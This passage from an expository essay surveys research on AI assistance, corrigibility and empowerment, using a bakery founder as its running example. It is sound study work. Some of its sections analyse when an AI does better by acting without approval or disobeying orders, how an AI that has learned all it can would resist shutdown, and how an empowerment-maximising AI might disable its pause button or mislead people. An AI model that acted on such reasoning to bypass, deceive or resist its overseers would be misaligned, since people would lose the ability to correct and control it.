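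*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in conversation instead, scoring them at 624 points in 198 dialogues. At some points, a model had to infer a need from a single detail. When a user mentioned that a project's coordinator was away, for example, a good reply would warn about the schedule. The best model passed at 72.9% of these points. Other points came after the user had said the job was finished, and a model passed only if it used an earlier detail to offer something new and useful. When one user was about to load a car with equipment for an event, a good reply suggested packing it in reverse order of installation. The best model at these later points, GPT-5.5, passed 37.2% of the time, and 14 of the 16 models passed less than 20% of the time.

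The second kind of help is closer to what the founder needs, because the user hasn't thought of the suggestion. Harfi and colleagues found that poor recall of earlier details didn't explain the low scores, and suspected that the scores partly reflect how models are disposed to respond. When they showed a model the scoring criteria, people preferred its replies to its usual ones in 80% of comparisons, excluding ties. So a model may be able to identify something useful and still not mention it.

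Newer models still have trouble working out what they don't know. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, while no other model passed 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already stated. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave seven leading agents 130 phone tasks with incomplete instructions. The agents struggled most to recognise which information they couldn't infer and had to get from the user.

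*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) has the set-up closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. A robot has only some of a person's goals, and a language model must name the rest from the person's plan. An answer counted only if it named every missing goal and no others, and the models had mixed success. Even a model with a perfect score would have missed the licence, because a plan can reveal only the goals used to make it.

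### From goals to resources

A resource's value to someone is the best result they can expect with it minus the best result they can expect without it. That value depends on what results actions lead to as well as on the person's goals, so an assistant cannot work it out from a better estimate of those goals alone.

This makes some omissions much easier to repair than others. If lava matters to Alice only because it would destroy the robot, a robot that knows what lava does will avoid it without a penalty, since a melted robot never reaches the target. But if the unknown terrain is a neighbour's flower bed, the robot could know everything about flowers and still not know that Alice minds. Reputation would be like lava if it mattered only because it brought in customers, and a robot that maximised money over ten years would protect it without instructions. The owner in the example loses out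 because she values reputation for its own sake and the robot doesn't know that.

The licence is a means to the founder's goals, so in principle the assistant can work out its value from them. If the assistant knows for certain whether she would want to open in the evenings, and knows that evening trade depends on a licence, it buys the better resource every time and averages 20 with the first section's numbers. If it knows her goals just as well but is unaware that she would need a licence, it buys the oven every time and averages 10, which is no better than deferring to her.

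The founder may have no goal about evenings for the assistant to infer, which is a harder problem. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026), a critique of assistants that act unprompted, argues that they can fill gaps a user knows about and sometimes bring out unexpressed wishes, but do not reach what the user has never conceived of. The founder's instructions, purchases and working hours would look the same whether or not she would come to love evening trade. Studying them would therefore leave the assistant with its initial estimate, which may reflect only how other bakers have felt about staying open late.

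That can still support a reasonable guess. If three-quarters of similar bakers ended up glad they had a licence, buying one is worth 22.5 on average, compared with 10 for the oven. But an assistant that treats this guess as her actual values has no reason to check it with her. Christiano raised this objection to estimating someone's values and then pursuing them. She may be in the other quarter, and she can stop the purchase only if the assistant tells her about it before paying.

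## A machine that lets a person veto its plan

An assistant that tells the founder about a purchase before paying for it gives her a veto. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine that could get around such a veto would leave it in place. In their game, a robot has one plan and three possible moves. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

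The robot aims only to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what the plan is worth to her. We write U for that worth and set the worth of switching off to 0.

| Robot's move | If she would allow the plan | If she would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Propose | U | 0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she knows U and judges correctly, so she stops the plan exactly when U is below zero. Proposing is then at least as good as either alternative:

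1. Acting is worth E(U), the robot's average estimate of U, and switching off is worth 0.
2. Proposing yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is worth E(max(U, 0)).
3. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E(U) and at least 0.

If the plan might be good or bad, the robot does strictly better by proposing it than by acting on it or switching off. She can stop a bad plan, which the robot would have carried out by acting, and she can allow a good one, which it would have given up by switching off. This is true even if the robot is 99% sure that she will like the plan.

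The argument fails if her choice is unrelated to U. If lightning triggered the switch instead, and was as likely to strike during a good plan as during a bad one, waiting for it would give the robot, on average, a result between those of acting and switching off. The robot could do at least as well by picking the better of the two. It has a reason to protect the switch only because her pressing it is evidence about what she wants.

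### When the person makes mistakes

People often misjudge things they have never come across. Suppose a machine could acquire an unfamiliar resource that has a 0.7 chance of being worth +20 to its principal and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20.

| What happens | Average result |
|---|---|
| The machine switches itself off | 0 |
| It acts | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 |
| It proposes to someone who sees the truth | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
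| It proposes to someone who blocks every bad plan but approves only half of the good ones | 0.7 × 0.5 × 20 = 7 |

The hesitant person in the last row blocks every bad plan, but the machine still does slightly better by acting without her approval. If she approved good plans at a rate p, letting her veto plans would be worth 14p, which is better than acting without her approval when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

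But the machine's reason for bypassing her depends on its estimate that the chance of a good result is 0.7. If the true chance is only 0.5, acting alone yields 0 and letting her veto the plan yields 5. At her approval rate, the machine should act alone only if the true chance is above two-thirds. Its estimate is barely above that, so a small overestimate is enough to make bypassing her the wrong choice.

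The bakery founder may be even more hesitant. If she refuses anything she hasn't heard of, the assistant gains nothing by proposing the licence without first explaining it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person's mistakes differently. Their person approves a plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). When β is close to zero she almost never errs, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. In between, she errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from proposing, compared with its best alternative, is

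Gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is how steeply, on average, her chance of approving rises with U, and C is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. So the robot has more reason to propose when it is less sure of the plan's worth and when her choices follow that worth more closely. Neither condition holds for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is sure of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

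This way of modelling mistakes probably overestimates how well a principal judges an unfamiliar resource. The founder may refuse a very valuable licence as readily as a slightly useful one, because she doesn't recognise the value of either.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to propose a plan but made it worse at choosing which one, so it produced less value. The loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

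When a machine is already confident in its plan, even a few mistakes by the person may make asking worse than acting. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answers are always right, asking and obeying is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. In a version where the range is −40 to 60, booking is worth 10, and asking and obeying is worth 18 if her answers are always right. By the same arithmetic, asking is then better as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

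Free information never makes a decision worse on average, but Rob would still not want to ask Alice because, as Neth points out, deferring to her also means doing what she says. If she errs 2% of the time in the first version, the hotel is still worth about 2.8 on average after she says no, so Rob would be glad to hear her answer and then book anyway.

Some machines might avoid a person's feedback even when it is free. Neth notes that decision rules giving extra weight to bad outcomes can favour avoiding information, since it might be misleading. A designer who makes a robot cautious to keep it out of lava may therefore weaken its reason to consult anyone. The guarantee that a machine should expect no loss from free information also assumes that the machine is certain to update its beliefs correctly, which no real machine can be.

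### What obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who orders an action at each step instead of vetoing plans. The robot either follows the order or does something else. They define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the average extra reward it earns for the person compared with doing as she ordered.

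A robot that always obeys a person can serve her only as well as her orders allow. The best robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and chooses the action it expects to be best for her. It can always choose the action she ordered, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better for her. If its model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot. It always obeys only if she never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences, because her orders are weaker evidence of them.

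If the robot's model of what the person cares about is wrong, disobeying can be worse than obeying. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that chose among ten actions, where the person cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models added irrelevant features to those ten were more obedient than they would have been with the right list, and still eventually earned the full autonomy advantage. Robots whose models left out some of the ten were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

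Suppose the bakery's assistant knows only that the founder likes money and free time, and she refuses a liquor licence that would bring in money and use none of her time. Refusing makes no sense however she weighs the two, so the assistant takes it for a mistake. Her real reason may be that her father drank. If so, the assistant has overlooked something that matters to her, just as she overlooked the licence, but the assistant is the one acting on its mistake.

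Milli and colleagues propose a test for gaps in the robot's list of features. The robot obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first order it received. The test uses a robot that adopts whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely. If its list is complete, this robot can almost always find preferences that explain a single order, so it should nearly always agree with that order. If it often disagrees, its list is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. The test improved the results when features were missing and made no difference otherwise.

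The test works only if the missing feature affects the early orders. The founder could give a hundred orders about flour without revealing what she thinks of alcohol. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, presents cases where programming errors in a machine's model of human values remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something easier to get right, such as one small, verified component. Giving the machine no uncertainty would be worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person doesn't always choose rationally, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

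### A machine that has learned all it can

A machine that defers because it has something to learn may stop once it has learned it. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the uncertainty approach, develops this into an objection:

1. A machine thinks that one of three goals is the right one and that humans know which. If it has to choose now, letting them switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves may beat gambling on one of the three.
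2. But it can also stay on, watch the humans until it has learned what it can, and then pursue its best estimate. If it is more capable than they are, it expects this to work better.
3. When it can learn nothing more, it averages over its remaining doubts and behaves like a machine with a fixed goal.
4. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off.

In the example with the unfamiliar resource, a machine that could find out for itself whether the plan was good would get 14 without asking. Giving the hesitant person a veto yields 7, and giving a perfect judge a veto would yield no more than 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

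This would do little harm if the machine had learned what people want, but it may reach a wrong conclusion that no further evidence would correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. When they try to switch it off, it asks for the colour, and once they answer "red", it needs nothing more from them.

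The same article describes an exchange between Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's creators, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute behind the objection. Russell replied that the paperclip AI behaves this way only because it gives no probability to anything else people might want, and that designers shouldn't build in such a belief. He argued that an AI with broader initial beliefs would keep acting cautiously and asking permission. People might also object to the AI staying switched on to watch them, for instance if the machine is blocking a railway line, so in his view it should ask before doing that too, unless doing so is certain to be harmless. Russell added that if the AI's final goal were only very slightly wrong, people would probably still do much better than they could without its help.

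Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop deferring once it expected that more evidence wasn't worth the effort of gathering, even if it was still uncertain. He also doubted that anyone could state a rule for learning human values that wouldn't leave the AI with values far from them. If someone did find one, people would have no need to switch the AI off, but that is different from the AI letting them. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected.

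Russell's reply weakens the paperclip example more than the general objection. Designers can easily avoid giving zero probability to a goal they have thought of, but they can overlook other goals as easily as the founder can. If they overlook the right goal, being unsure among several wrong ones doesn't help an AI reach it.

An assistant may have a reason to defer for longer when the person it serves hasn't yet formed a view, because it can't learn everything by watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a case where even a perfect choice can't reveal which goal a person has, because every action that is best for her true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose one action is best for her true goal, that action and one more are equally good for the other goal, and she picks at random among the best. An observer who starts at even odds between the two goals and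 sees her take the shared action can be only two-thirds sure of the true one.

The founder's purchases could leave the assistant in this position for years. It would then have a reason to consult her even after learning all it could from watching, unless it decided that her answers would tell it nothing new.

### When each side sees something different

The original game assumes the person knows everything relevant about the plan, but the founder doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has private information.

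In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has a program that works properly on only one of them. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the program is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the program is worth in each.

| Her system | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
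|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but can't tell her which program it has, her best policy is to approve only if she has version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore serves her better by sometimes acting without asking, even though they both want the same thing and she reasons correctly.

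Garber and colleagues prove that if the person has all the information the assistant has, the assistant can always defer to her without loss, and that if the assistant has all the information she has, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving her more information or giving the assistant less can make it defer less often. So informing the person a little better in order to strengthen human control may weaken it.

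Full communication solves the problem. If the assistant can say which program it has, she approves only when it matches her system, the average rises to 2, and the assistant can ask every time. More generally, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision. But limited communication can reduce deference, just as a little extra information can. So giving the founder a partial account of the cap won't necessarily make her veto more useful than giving her none.

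### Ranking deference above the task

All the machines so far defer only when they expect it to give a better result. Christiano suggested that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, which requires a machine that defers even when it expects a worse one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design for this, using the narrower meaning of corrigible, where the machine accepts correction and shutdown. The machine has five objectives, in order of priority:

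1. Propose plans and wait for a decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Make only true statements.
4. Leave other future options much as they were.
5. Do the task well.

The machine adds up its weighted scores on these objectives, and the first four have weights large enough that success at the task can't make up for failure on them. In the example with the unfamiliar resource, task results range from −20 to 20. If the task's weight is 1, Nayebi's conditions require the weight on deference to be more than 20. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting scores −1, so this gives waiting an advantage of more than 40, while the best and worst task results differ by only 40. The machine therefore proposes the plan to the hesitant person even though it expects 7 from proposing and 8 from acting. If its estimate is right, she loses 1 on average compared with acting. If the true chance of a good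 result is 0.5, she gains 5.

The objectives are separate because, as Nayebi proves, no single reward added up over time can make a machine corrigible in every setting where it can switch off, tamper with its own reward, or cause disasters that the reward doesn't penalise.

In a one-round game, a machine with the five objectives provably waits for a decision, preserves the switch and tells the truth. Nayebi extends the guarantee to longer interactions and to machines that create other machines. If the machine has learned its objectives slightly wrong or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation stays within a limit, which in the one-round game is proportional to the size of the errors. But if an attacker can modify the machine, no general method can determine whether the altered version will ever break the rules, though checking over a limited period is feasible.

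These are mathematical results, and Nayebi acknowledges that someone still has to train a machine to learn each objective accurately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for preferences that give shutdown commands strict priority over all other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks can compensate for ignoring a shutdown command. Nayebi's finite weights achieve the same priority only because the task reward has an upper limit.

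Nayebi proves that a corrigible machine can still be harmful on average, and that a beneficial machine need not be corrigible. The five objectives guarantee an average task result of at least zero if the person stops the machine whenever, given what she knows, stopping looks better than continuing, and if being switched off is not itself harmful on average.

A founder who blocks every unfamiliar plan satisfies the first condition and avoids bad purchases, but she never gets the licence. The third objective doesn't help her, because a machine that stays silent makes no false statements and so fully satisfies it. Only the task objective, which ranks last, gives the machine a reason to explain the cap. The fourth objective compares the machine's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so the machine isn't penalised for failing to get the last licence.

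### When to hand over decisions

A veto also takes the principal's time, so she may prefer to let the machine make some decisions without asking. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when she should do this if she is unsure how good the machine is. It considers how accurate the machine's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which actions and problems are open to it.

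They begin with a very demanding standard, under which a principal "values" an agent if, in every possible decision, she would rather let it choose than choose for herself. If the principal and agent share values, this is equivalent to what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects a quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, she must also come to agree with the agent's preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. Whenever she would then prefer one action to another, the agent must prefer it too.

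So a principal should not hand over every decision to an AI whose goals only roughly match hers, but she can still hand over certain kinds. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a bet that wins 1 − x dollars if it rains and loses x dollars if it doesn't. The agent has the same goals as she does but is underconfident. It gives rain a 60% chance on days when, in her view, it is certain to rain, and a 40% chance on days when, in her view, it is certain to stay dry.

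The agent accepts the bet when its probability of rain is above x. If x is 0.5, it accepts only on rainy days and makes her 25 cents on average, while she would expect nothing by choosing for herself. If x is 0.3, they would both always accept, and if x is 0.9, they would both always refuse. She therefore expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself, and sometimes better. Yet she doesn't totally trust the agent. If x is 0.9 and she hears that it gives rain a 60% chance, she knows it will rain and wants to bet, but the agent still refuses.

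When the principal doesn't know which decisions will arise, Herrmann and colleagues compare her average score with the agent's. She scores herself on the problems she would face and the agent on the problems it would face. For bets that a person can accept or refuse, the score is the total amount at stake in wrong decisions minus the winnings from bets that were right to accept, so a lower score is better.

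In one example, Alice can open three boxes with uncertain payoffs, and Bob can open the same three and two more that contain only gains. They have the same beliefs, values and decision rule. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, so she should delegate to him, even if he charges a fee, as long as it is smaller than the difference. Having more options can also make delegation worse, because an AI may have harmful options that the principal lacks, such as sophisticated ways to manipulate people.

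To use these scores, the founder needs to estimate which problems the assistant will face and how well it will handle them. She can't include the licence, because she has never thought of it. She could instead judge the assistant by its record, handing over small decisions first and seeing how they turn out. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this trial and error for low-stakes, repeated choices, and in their preliminary simulations it led principals towards the best policy. They also warn that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The founder could learn something about the assistant's competence from a year of good flour orders, but very little about whether to let it spend her oven money on a licence she can't resell.

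## An assistant that protects a person's options

An assistant could try to help the founder by working out how much she will be able to do with a licence and without one, and then trying to keep her range of options wide. It would not have to judge what a licence is worth to her or whether she would enjoy opening in the evenings. Keeping options open then becomes a goal that a machine can pursue. Economists studied why people value open options long before anyone built such a machine.

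### Why a longer menu can be worth more

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who pick a menu now and an item from it later. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak tonight, and so may prefer a menu with both. Kreps considered people for whom a menu is never worse than a shorter menu contained in it, and showed that their choices make sense as those of someone uncertain about her future tastes. The economist Sadowski writes the value of a menu A as

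V(A) = Σ π(s) × max over x in A of u_s(x)

Here s is a taste she might turn out to have, π(s) is the weight she gives that taste, and u_s(x) is what item x would be worth to her with that taste. With the first section's numbers, the oven alone is worth 10, the licence alone is worth 15, and a menu with both is worth 20, because she would take the licence half the time and the oven the other half.

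But the founder gives no weight to a taste for evenings. To her, the menu with both is worth 10, the same as the oven alone, so she would give up nothing to keep the licence. Ahn and Sarver describe when a person's choices of menus and her later choices from them together show that she completely overlooked some of her future tastes. An assistant that followed the founder's preference for flexibility would let the licence go. To protect it, the assistant has to consider tastes she overlooked.

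Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related point in 1974 about irreversible decisions, such as developing a natural area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam is worth 6 and would flood a valley worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. If the planner must decide now, building is better on average, because the valley's average worth is 5. But suppose she can wait a year and learn the valley's worth, though waiting reduces the dam's value to 5. She can then build if the valley is worth 0 and keep it if it is worth 10. Waiting yields 7.5 on average, so she should wait even if she doesn't mind risk.

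Doing nothing keeps both choices available in the valley, but in the bakery it eventually loses the licence, so an assistant that wants to keep the choice open there may have to buy something.

### Measuring what a person can bring about

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the state of the world some fixed number of steps later:

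Empowerment = max over p(A) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

A is her action or sequence of actions, S is the later state, and H is uncertainty in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before her actions are known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The formula takes the maximum over all the ways she could mix her actions, so it measures what she could do rather than predicting what she will do.

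If each action leads reliably to its own outcome, H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is then highest when all the outcomes are equally likely, and this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes.

| Outcomes she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 2 bits |

Reliability matters too. If she can aim for either of two outcomes but gets the wrong one 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. If she gets the wrong one half the time, she has none.

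A founder who can only trade by day has 0 bits of choice about when to trade, and a licence that lets her choose between days and evenings gives her 1 bit. The assistant can calculate this without knowing whether she likes evenings or has ever thought about them, so it can find a reason to protect the licence even if she overlooks it.

### Opening doors and landing spacecraft

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses the measure to train assistants. In its example, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that wrongly infers she wants B opens only that door, whereas one that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. The other two doors would not add to her empowerment, because one is too small for her and the other leads to the same place as C, so the robot leaves them shut.

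The researchers tested this on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and only the assistant could move them. The table shows the results when she started in the centre.

| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers her goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
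| Infers her goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the person's goal worked best when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the space she wanted. She then stood beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made progress. Maximising her empowerment took longer but avoided this problem.

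Du and colleagues also tried the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate during play, so they simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot that received a bonus for this variety and 50 with one that didn't. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. Both copilots earned rewards for landing at the right site, so the experiment supports adding empowerment to a task objective, not replacing the objective with it.

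### Learning empowerment from behaviour

Random simulations become a poor guide as the world gets more complicated. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead train an assistant to maximise "effective empowerment":

Effective empowerment = E( Σ γ^t × I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t) )

I is the information that the person's action a_t, taken in state s_t, carries about s⁺, the state at a random later time. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the assistant looks. The calculation uses the actions she actually takes instead of the most informative mix of actions available to her.

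The assistant learns to estimate this from experience:

1. It acts alongside the person and stores what happens.
2. One model learns to pick out the state that really followed from a batch of others, given the current state and both of their actions.
3. Another model learns to do the same without seeing the person's action.
4. The difference between the two models' scores shows how much her action affected what came later, and the assistant receives that difference as its reward.

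A theorem connects this to the person's own rewards. If J is her average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently she picks better actions, then, for a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J

High effective empowerment guarantees some minimum reward. The proof first shows that, in the long run, her action can reveal no more about the future than it reveals about her goal. It then shows that her action can reveal much about her goal only if her choices significantly affect her reward, since otherwise she would choose almost at random.

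The theorem requires strong assumptions. Her chance of choosing an action must rise exponentially with its value to her, and her goals must be drawn uniformly from all possible states. J averages over those goals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help a particular person with a particular goal. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached and that the starting point stops mattering in the long run, so it doesn't apply to a world where the last licence can disappear for good.

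Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. The table gives the average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
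| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In tests without real people, the new method performed best in every kitchen, though in two of them the random assistant did better than both older methods.

Neither definition works for the founder. Effective empowerment depends on what she does, and she would act the same with or without a licence, so having one doesn't increase it. The original measure counts buying a licence as something she can already do, even though she has never heard of it, so an assistant using that measure has no reason to tell her about it.

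### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real choice.

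The method cuts existing programs off at random points and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that came next. It then trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so a person typing it has little influence at that moment.

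In simulations, Gemma 3 27B played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. It solved 17.6% of them with a trained Llama 3.1 8B as its assistant, and at most 7.0% when the assistant was untrained or trained with another method.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the trained assistant and the other was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions.

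| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly preferred the trained assistant, but it also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and that alone may explain the preference. Comparing it with an untrained assistant that interrupted equally rarely would help separate the two explanations. The study also used a much looser threshold, letting the assistant learn from continuations with a total probability as low as about 6%, whereas the simulation required about 80%.

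The method's central assumption is that predictable steps matter little, which works for routine code but would fail the founder. She has overlooked the alternative, so anyone who knows her plans can predict that she will buy the oven. An assistant trained this way would therefore treat the purchase as routine and make it for her.

### Sharing power among many people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, set out an objective that covers everyone an AI affects. They start from what people can achieve instead of how much information their actions carry. A goal is any condition someone might want the world to meet. For each possible goal g, the AI estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if she wanted it, with a discount for delay. It then combines these estimates:

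Power of one person: I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Power of everyone now: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Long-term power: L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γ^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ ]

The first sum is over goals, the second over people and the third over time. Heitzig and Potham derive these forms from a list of requirements. For one person, an unattainable goal must add nothing, and a reliable route to one goal must count for more than the same total probability split between two. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which makes four goals, each attainable half of the time, count the same as one certain goal.

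Moving power from someone with more to someone with less must raise the total across people, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, which makes P zero. If one of them falls to 0 bits, P stays below zero however much the other gains. A higher ξ makes it harder for gains to larger groups to outweigh a loss to the weakest person. The remaining parameters make the AI avoid periods when people have little power and uncertainty about how much they will have.

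The AI needs a model of how the world works, a list of possible goals, and a model of how each person would behave if she had each goal, including her mistakes and her expectations of others. It doesn't have to know or guess what anyone wants. The model of behavior could help the founder. If she wanted to open in the evenings but hadn't heard of the cap, she would apply too late, so C for that goal would be close to zero. Telling her about the cap would raise C. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to inform and teach people for reasons like this, though they offer it as an intuition and not a theorem.

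Their analysis of simple cases predicts several other behaviours:

- **It limits the number of options.** A person who makes mistakes does worse with a very long menu. The best length is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 if β is 3 and ζ is 2.
- **It asks for confirmation.** If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, asking her to confirm once raises her score for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly.
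- **It makes binding promises.** A person can plan better when she knows what the AI will do.
- **It usually lets people pause it but not destroy it.** A pause takes away its help for a while, whereas destruction takes it away permanently. If people seem likely to pause it too often, it may disable that button too.

The last prediction conflicts with corrigibility, since an error in the AI's model of human power could also lead it to block the people trying to correct it. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them cooperate, or gain more power for itself than it gives to people. Because the formula will almost certainly miss some part of what power is, they recommend maximising L only softly, so that the AI favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. They left tests of the approach to a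 companion paper.

### Worthless options and missing ones

The licence adds 1 bit if it lets the founder choose between days and evenings, and the oven adds 1 bit if it lets her choose between bread and cakes. An assistant that only counts bits would value them equally, although one may be worth three times as much to her. If the oven could instead make eight kinds of roll that nobody wants, it would add 3 bits, and the assistant would prefer it to the licence. Du and colleagues' robot ignores a second door to the same room, but it would open a door to an empty room unless someone had told it the room was useless.

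Counting goals instead of states doesn't remove this problem. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their count depends on how finely someone divides the list of goals. "Trade in the evenings" might be one entry, or separate entries for a wine bar, a supper club and a pizza night. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list, but then the result depends on how finely the world model divides states.

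An assistant also can't protect an option that its model leaves out. With this approach, the assistant doesn't need to know what the founder wants, but it still has to know what her resources make possible.

### People who want fewer options

Sometimes a person wants to give options up. Someone trying to eat less sugar may prefer a kitchen without cake, but Kreps's rule about longer menus excludes that preference. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended his analysis to allow a preference for commitment in some circumstances.

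An assistant that maximises empowerment can work against the person it serves. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft that has landed can no longer reach other places. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to stop them from having one for that reason.

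Heitzig and Potham offer a partial reply. In their example, the AI may ask a person to confirm an order, though it eventually obeys, because if it never let her reach a goal, that goal would count as unattainable. But their calculation is for an AI that considers only her power at that moment. An AI that also counted all the options she would lose over the next twenty years might weigh her decision to have a child differently.

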